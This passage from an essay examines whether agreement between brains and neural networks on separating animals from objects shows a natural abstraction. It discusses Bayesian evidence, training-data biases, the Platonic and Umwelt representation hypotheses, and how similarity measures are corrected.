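Even if animacy is a natural abstraction, it need not be the first, or largest, division in a brain or a network. The conditions for a natural latent concern information, and the amount of information does not depend on how strongly a system responds. Stretching a network's animacy dimension can make animacy the largest division without adding any information about it. The theorem therefore does not predict that animacy will be the largest division, though a dissimilarity matrix can show whether it is.

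The theorem also doesn't predict the order of learning. It assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, so it applies only after they have finished learning. Even if every good learner ends up with a hierarchy that contains both "animal" and "bird", a network could still learn "bird" first, as the theory of Saxe and colleagues allows.

Whether a distinction is a natural abstraction is connected to how early a network learns it. A distinction that many features share is easy to recover from any of them, which helps it meet the redundancy condition. It also tends to be strong in the data, which helps a network learn it early. But a network can also learn a distinction early because of superficial differences in the colours and layout of the photographs, as may have happened in Khilar's image generator. Learning animacy late would not show that animacy is unnatural, and if a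 network learned it first, researchers would still have to check that it had not just learned a difference in background.

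## Whether agreement between systems is evidence of shared abstractions

The mathematical definition of a natural latent does not settle whether animacy is a natural abstraction, so much of the case for it rests on the agreement that researchers have observed between brains and networks. Written out in full, the argument from agreement has five premises:

1. High-level visual cortex divides things first by animacy.
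2. Artificial networks do so too.
3. The division is the same in both.
4. The systems arrived at it independently.
5. The structure of the world explains the agreement better than rival explanations do.

The cortex separates clear cases of animals and objects more strongly than it makes most other distinctions, at least in picture sets with many animals. Some networks have a similar first division, but in many others animacy is easy to decode while other distinctions are larger. Brains and networks agree about ordinary animals and objects, but the back of ventral temporal cortex groups a cow-shaped mug with cows, while the older networks group it with mugs.

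A weaker claim remains, that brains and many networks separate most animals from most objects. This agreement could still be evidence of a shared abstraction if the systems are independent and no other explanation fits it as well.

### How much ten networks can show

Suppose the hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads a wide range of learners to separate animals from objects. If it is true, any given network shows the split with probability 0.9. If it is false, a network still shows the split with probability 0.3, perhaps because of some accident of its design. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a result on the odds:

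new odds = old odds × P(result | true) / P(result | false)

Finding the split in one network multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Finding it in ten independent networks multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which would move someone from 1,000 to 1 against the hypothesis to 59 to 1 in favour. But if all ten networks inherited the split from one dataset, the other nine results add almost no evidence to the first. The ten together multiply the odds by only about 3, which would leave the same person at more than 300 to 1 against.

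Real networks fall somewhere in between, and even a small chance of a shared cause greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is false, there is a 5% chance that the training pictures force the split on every network. The probability that all ten networks show it is then at least 0.05. If the hypothesis is true and each network independently has a 90% chance of showing the split, all ten show it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The ten results therefore multiply the odds of the hypothesis by at most 0.35/0.05, which is 7. Testing more networks trained on the same pictures would not help, because a hundred out of a hundred would fit a shared cause better than a 90% success rate.

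Networks without the split also count as evidence, and each one multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. If six of ten independent networks had the split and four did not, the odds would fall to about 30% of their original value. A list of networks that separate animals from objects is therefore of little use without a list of the networks that don't.

### Who chose the pictures

Many of the networks in these comparisons learned from ImageNet. Of its 1,000 standard classes, 398 are animals, including nearly 120 kinds of dog. Only three classes name people: a ballplayer, a bridegroom and a scuba diver.

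If the classes are about equally large, 40% of the pictures show animals, so the difference between animals and everything else has almost as much weight as it could. It would have far less in a random sample of the things in a kitchen or a street.

People also influence what networks learn when they are trained without labels. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, describe the training data for DINOv3, a recent network of this kind. Its developers started with about 17 billion web images from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, and narrowed them down to 1.7 billion. People post pictures of what interests them, and ten-month-olds already look at people and animals for longer than at objects.

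If the brain's division between animals and objects makes people want to look at animals, they will photograph animals more often, and the division will be prominent in any network trained on the photographs. The network would then agree with the cortex partly because the cortex influenced its training data.

Photographers' choices can't fully explain the division, though. Its size also depends on how far apart animals and objects are in the network, and that distance comes partly from features people didn't choose, such as animals' legs, fur and eyes. Human selection therefore explains why the division comes first in some networks better than it explains why they have it at all. People also influence the distance, since they tend to photograph cows in fields and cups on tables, and a network can learn to use the background.

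In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen by similarity and, in another session, to arrange captions of the same photographs. The average dissimilarity matrices for photographs and captions correlated at 0.78. The researchers then used the arrangements to predict patterns in the visual cortex of eight other people who had looked at the photographs. The caption arrangements predicted these patterns almost as well as the photograph arrangements, with peak correlations of 0.35 and 0.36 respectively. The caption arrangements still predicted the patterns when the researchers used only those made by people who had not yet seen the photographs.

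Simkova and colleagues conclude that people's concepts reflect stable relations in the external world. Their result also means that a network trained on captioned images gets much of the human similarity structure from its training data, so its agreement with visual cortex is weaker evidence that it arrived at that structure independently.

Some studies share test pictures as well as training pictures. Thorat and colleagues trained their classifier on VGG-16's responses to 960 pictures, half of them of animals, taken from the set Kiani and colleagues had shown to monkeys. The 92 pictures Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed to people came from the same set. If those pictures exaggerate the difference between animals and objects, they will exaggerate it in all three studies.

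### Changing the training

Researchers can test how much the agreement depends on the training data by changing only that data. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision* (Mehrer et al., 2021) reported that networks trained on 565 everyday categories matched high-level visual cortex better than networks trained on ImageNet. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell et al., 2024) reported controlled comparisons among 224 networks, in which the training pictures affected how well a network predicted brain activity more than its design or task did.

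Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch so that they could vary data, size and amount of training separately. They used regression to predict brain activity from each network, with fMRI data from eight people and magnetic recordings from four. In the largest version, the average correlation between predicted and measured activity across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. The average is low because it covers much of the brain, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Size mattered less than training. Among four versions trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the correlation was 0.096 for the smallest and 0.107 for one with about 50 times as many weights.

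To test whether the kind of training image matters, one study trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. Training improved the match with the brain in all three, so some of the resemblance doesn't depend on everyday scenes. But the network trained on everyday photographs matched the brain significantly better than the other two, in both early visual cortex and the frontal lobe.

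The satellite version comes close to a network that has never seen an animal, because each pixel in its training images covered about 60 centimetres of ground and a cow would be about four pixels long. It would be informative to know whether this network separates animals from objects, but Raugel and colleagues measured overall similarity to the brain, using regressions that reweight the network's features. Their participants viewed everyday photographs or pictures of everyday things. The network trained on such photographs may have matched the brain better partly because the test pictures resembled its training pictures.

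Xu and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience*, trained AlexNet on pictures without faces. It still developed face-selective units, although they were less selective than usual. Monkeys seem to depend more on seeing faces. Arcaro and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, raised monkeys that never saw a face. These monkeys developed patches for other categories but not the usual face-selective ones. Learning from other things can therefore give a network some face features, but it is not enough to produce the normal organisation in a monkey's brain.

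A similar experiment on animacy could train one network with animals removed from the training set and another with an equal number of vehicles removed, then compare the networks' distances between animals and objects without reweighting. If the division survived the removal of animals, general features such as curvature and texture would be enough to produce it, and the division would be hard to call a representation of animals. If it disappeared, that would not count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which does not require a learner to summarise things absent from its training data.

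A more revealing test would keep the animals but use pictures that no person chose to take, such as those from cameras that take a picture every ten minutes wherever they happen to point. Motion-triggered wildlife cameras would not help, because they would also select for animals.

### One reality behind all the data

The best-known argument that the world itself explains convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on photographs or text are converging on the same statistical model of the reality that produced both. The paper compares photographs and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all the prisoners can see of the things outside.

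"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations. It then compared vision networks that processed only pictures from Wikipedia with language models that processed only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities it represented between captions matched those the vision networks represented between the corresponding pictures.

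"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways to differ. If separating animals from objects helps with many tasks, all three reasons suggest that capable networks should come to do it, however they learn.

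Huh and colleagues measured agreement by finding each picture's ten nearest neighbours in both systems and calculating the share that matched. The highest score between vision and language models was 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. They also acknowledge that different kinds of data carry different information, and that AI researchers often aim for humanlike systems, which could produce convergence.

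Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. In that world, some networks that learn which observations occur close together end up with the same similarities:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. Two things are similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Huh and colleagues tested the formula on colours in photographs and recovered roughly the layout that people perceive. Language models trained only on text gave a similar layout.

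The formula does not obviously favour animacy when applied to objects. Suppose cows appear in 2% of scenes, grass in 20%, and both together in 1.6%. Leaving out the constant, the similarity between cows and grass is log(0.016/0.004), or 1.4. If fish also appear in 2% of scenes, but cows and fish appear together in only 0.01%, their similarity is log(0.0001/0.0004), or −1.4. A network that followed the formula would place cows much closer to grass than to fish. All networks could converge on the same representation of reality without grouping animals together, so the Platonic hypothesis predicts an animacy division only if the networks' tasks require one.

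An argument by Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, suits animacy better. They argue that relying on unreliable cues takes more information as a learner's surroundings become more varied. A green background is a good cue to animals in fields and a poor one in living rooms, so a learner that relies on it must store exceptions for each new setting. Suppose that a rule based on limbs and movement takes 1,000 more bits to store than the background rule, but the background rule needs 50 extra bits per setting. Beyond 20 settings, the rule based on limbs and movement takes fewer bits in total. Brains and networks with limited resources should then both arrive at it, even though they learn very differently.

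Dittrich and Kinne recognise that shared image statistics, shared tasks and similar designs might be enough to explain the match between brains and networks. They propose keeping the data and the design fixed while varying the range of changes a network is trained on. If they are right, this range should help predict how brainlike a network is, even among networks that recognise objects equally well.

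More recent evidence for convergence comes from networks that learned from brain recordings. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such networks from five families on EEG from six people watching three hours of a television comedy. Networks that captured standard properties of the EEG signal more accurately were also more similar to networks from other families. Similarity to vision and language models depended on the measure used. Since these networks did not learn from photographs, photographers' choices cannot explain their convergence with each other. But this convergence concerns patterns in brain activity over time, and the study did not test animacy.

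Convergence could also come from the way networks learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of training, partly because certain behaviours recur across networks, including similar representations. Such a theory might explain some of the agreement between networks through the mathematics of gradual learning, which Saxe and colleagues used to explain the order in which simple networks learn distinctions. This would explain agreement among networks better than their agreement with brains, which probably learn differently.

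*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that systems trained on different kinds of data share a structure of meaning, but rejects the Platonic account of it on philosophical grounds. The Platonic account treats reality as a probability distribution over events. The paper objects that a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. The wording of the Platonic account does invite this objection, but its formula for similarity partly answers it by specifying one representation on which networks could converge.

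### What the measures can detect

Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more layers to choose from.

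To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pictures in one system many times, so that any similarity that remained was due to chance. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a τ of 0.40 shrinks to 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. On a measure that compares the similarities between all pictures at once, the correlation between scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are close neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall layout.

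A nearest-neighbour score can hardly detect a division of everything into two groups, because the division is a feature of the overall layout. Suppose that two systems both separate 512 animals from 512 objects and otherwise arrange them at random. Each picture's ten nearest neighbours come from the 511 others in its group, so about 2% of them will match between the systems, compared with 1% if the systems had nothing in common. Now suppose instead that both systems group the pictures into the same 90 or so tight clusters, such as spaniels and teapots. The score will be close to 100% even if one system keeps all the animal clusters together and the other scatters them among plants and furniture.

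The agreement that survives the correction therefore provides almost no evidence about animacy. However, the result that mostly disappears is a trend, in which agreement increases with ability. If small and large networks separated animals from objects about equally well, they would agree, but their agreement would not increase with ability.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that vision and language models agree on coarse structure but disagree on detail. They point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures is about 1% of the set, which is enough to match a car with other cars but not with the same model in the same pose. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision networks, and for pairs of language models,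 fell much less.

Koepke and colleagues also used RSA on ImageNet photographs and 500-word captions written by an AI model, keeping only the largest dimensions of each system. The correlation between vision and language peaked at 0.75 with three dimensions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. This result is more relevant to animacy than any nearest-neighbour score. ImageNet contains so many animals that one of the three dimensions could well separate them from everything else, although the researchers do not identify what the dimensions represent. They also note that broad agreement is expected when the training data overlap, so the best evidence for a shared coarse division comes from systems that may not be independent.

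*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the nearest-neighbour score compares only nearby pictures and ignores exact distances, while the global measures compare all the pictures and depend on the distances. To separate these two differences, the paper joins all 1,024 pictures into a tree with the shortest possible total length for each system, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two systems share. By this measure, agreement across the whole set also rose with ability, even after the correction.

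Agreement fell when the comparison also required linked pictures to be about equally far apart in both systems. When a 10% difference in distance reduced a link's weight to 37%, only 39% of the nearest-neighbour agreement and 35% of the tree agreement remained.

The tree is also a poor test of animacy. If animals and objects form two well-separated clusters, only one of the tree's 1,023 links connects them. Whether animacy is the first division depends on how wide the gap between the clusters is compared with other differences, and the systems agree least on distances.

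Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show what the shared division represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates the Platonic hypothesis to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If a group of neurons responds to both cows and cow-shaped mugs, it might represent cows and misrepresent the mugs, or it might correctly represent things that look like cows. Correlations between responses and pictures are consistent with both interpretations. Knowing how a system uses the response helps to decide between them, so the paper suggests analysing representations through the tasks they serve.

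### Overlapping worlds

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems' representations agree where the systems share constraints and differ where they don't. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, but it doesn't see red. An organism's constraints are its senses, body, goals, resources and surroundings, and the equivalents for a network are its design, training data and task.

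On this view, brains and networks agree because most of the networks researchers have tested learned from photographs people took and categories people named, in training designed to be useful to people. Their designers also took ideas from the brain, such as the sequence of layers. Results from such a narrow sample can't show that every capable system would form the same representations.

The hypothesis can also explain why systems differ. Many of their differences are systematic, whereas if all systems were converging on one ideal representation, the differences should look like errors that disappear as systems improve. Networks trained in the usual way rely more on texture than people do, and animals of different species that live in the same place can represent it differently. The cow-shaped mug is another example. An animal can be fooled by a lookalike without much harm, but a network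 trained on object names is penalized whenever it takes a mug for a cow.

Overlapping constraints predict a strong animacy division in systems that have to deal with animals, or that learn from creatures that do. Monkeys, dogs and people all live among animals that may be companions, food or threats. Networks trained on people's photographs learn from images that reflect human interest in animals. There is no reason to expect the division in a network trained on microscope images.

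The main weakness of this account is that it can explain any agreement by overlapping constraints and any disagreement by different ones, unless researchers specify beforehand which constraints matter. The overlap may also come from the world itself, since any creature that moves around will meet others that move by themselves and will usually benefit from telling them apart from stones. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, may be universal, but they expect them to be few.

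The two hypotheses are therefore closer on animacy than on most things. The natural abstraction hypothesis also covers a wide range of learners rather than all of them, so the dispute is partly over how wide that range is. In the calculation about the ten networks, the probability of 0.3 for a split without the hypothesis was much too low if the alternative is overlapping constraints, which also predict the split in networks trained on human photographs. If the probability is instead 0.85, each network multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.85, or 1.06, and ten fully independent networks multiply them by 1.8.

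### Where the predictions differ

Better evidence would come from cases in which the explanations make different predictions about animacy.

| Test | One shared reality | Overlapping constraints | Effect of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable networks | Agreement about animals and objects increases | It increases only if data and tasks become more alike | Any increase disappears after correction |
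| Pictures that nobody chose | The division remains | It weakens unless the task involves animals | Its rank changes with the share of animals |
| Animal-shaped objects | Capable systems come to agree | Systems with different needs continue to disagree | Results change with the distance measure |
| Systems with no human data | The division appears if their experience is varied enough | It appears only if animals matter to them | Results change with the test pictures |

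Results so far bear mainly on the first and third tests. In the comparison by Storrs and colleagues, deeper and more accurate networks did not match human cortex better. Larger versions of DINOv3 did match it slightly better after reweighting. Neither study measured animacy separately. CLIP's halfway position on animal-shaped objects might be a step towards agreement with the cortex, but CLIP also learned from captions, so its constraints overlap more with people's. Neither test clearly favours a single shared reality over overlapping constraints.

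Other animals may be more informative than networks because they do not learn from human-made datasets such as ImageNet. However, the dogs that Boch and colleagues scanned lived with people, and the only animals in the pictures they saw were dogs and humans. A better test would use an animal that shares neither our homes nor our recent ancestry, such as an octopus or a crow, and pictures that include insects and fish as well as faces. If the animal's visual system also separated animals from objects more strongly than it separated other things, neither training on human photographs nor living with people could be the reason.
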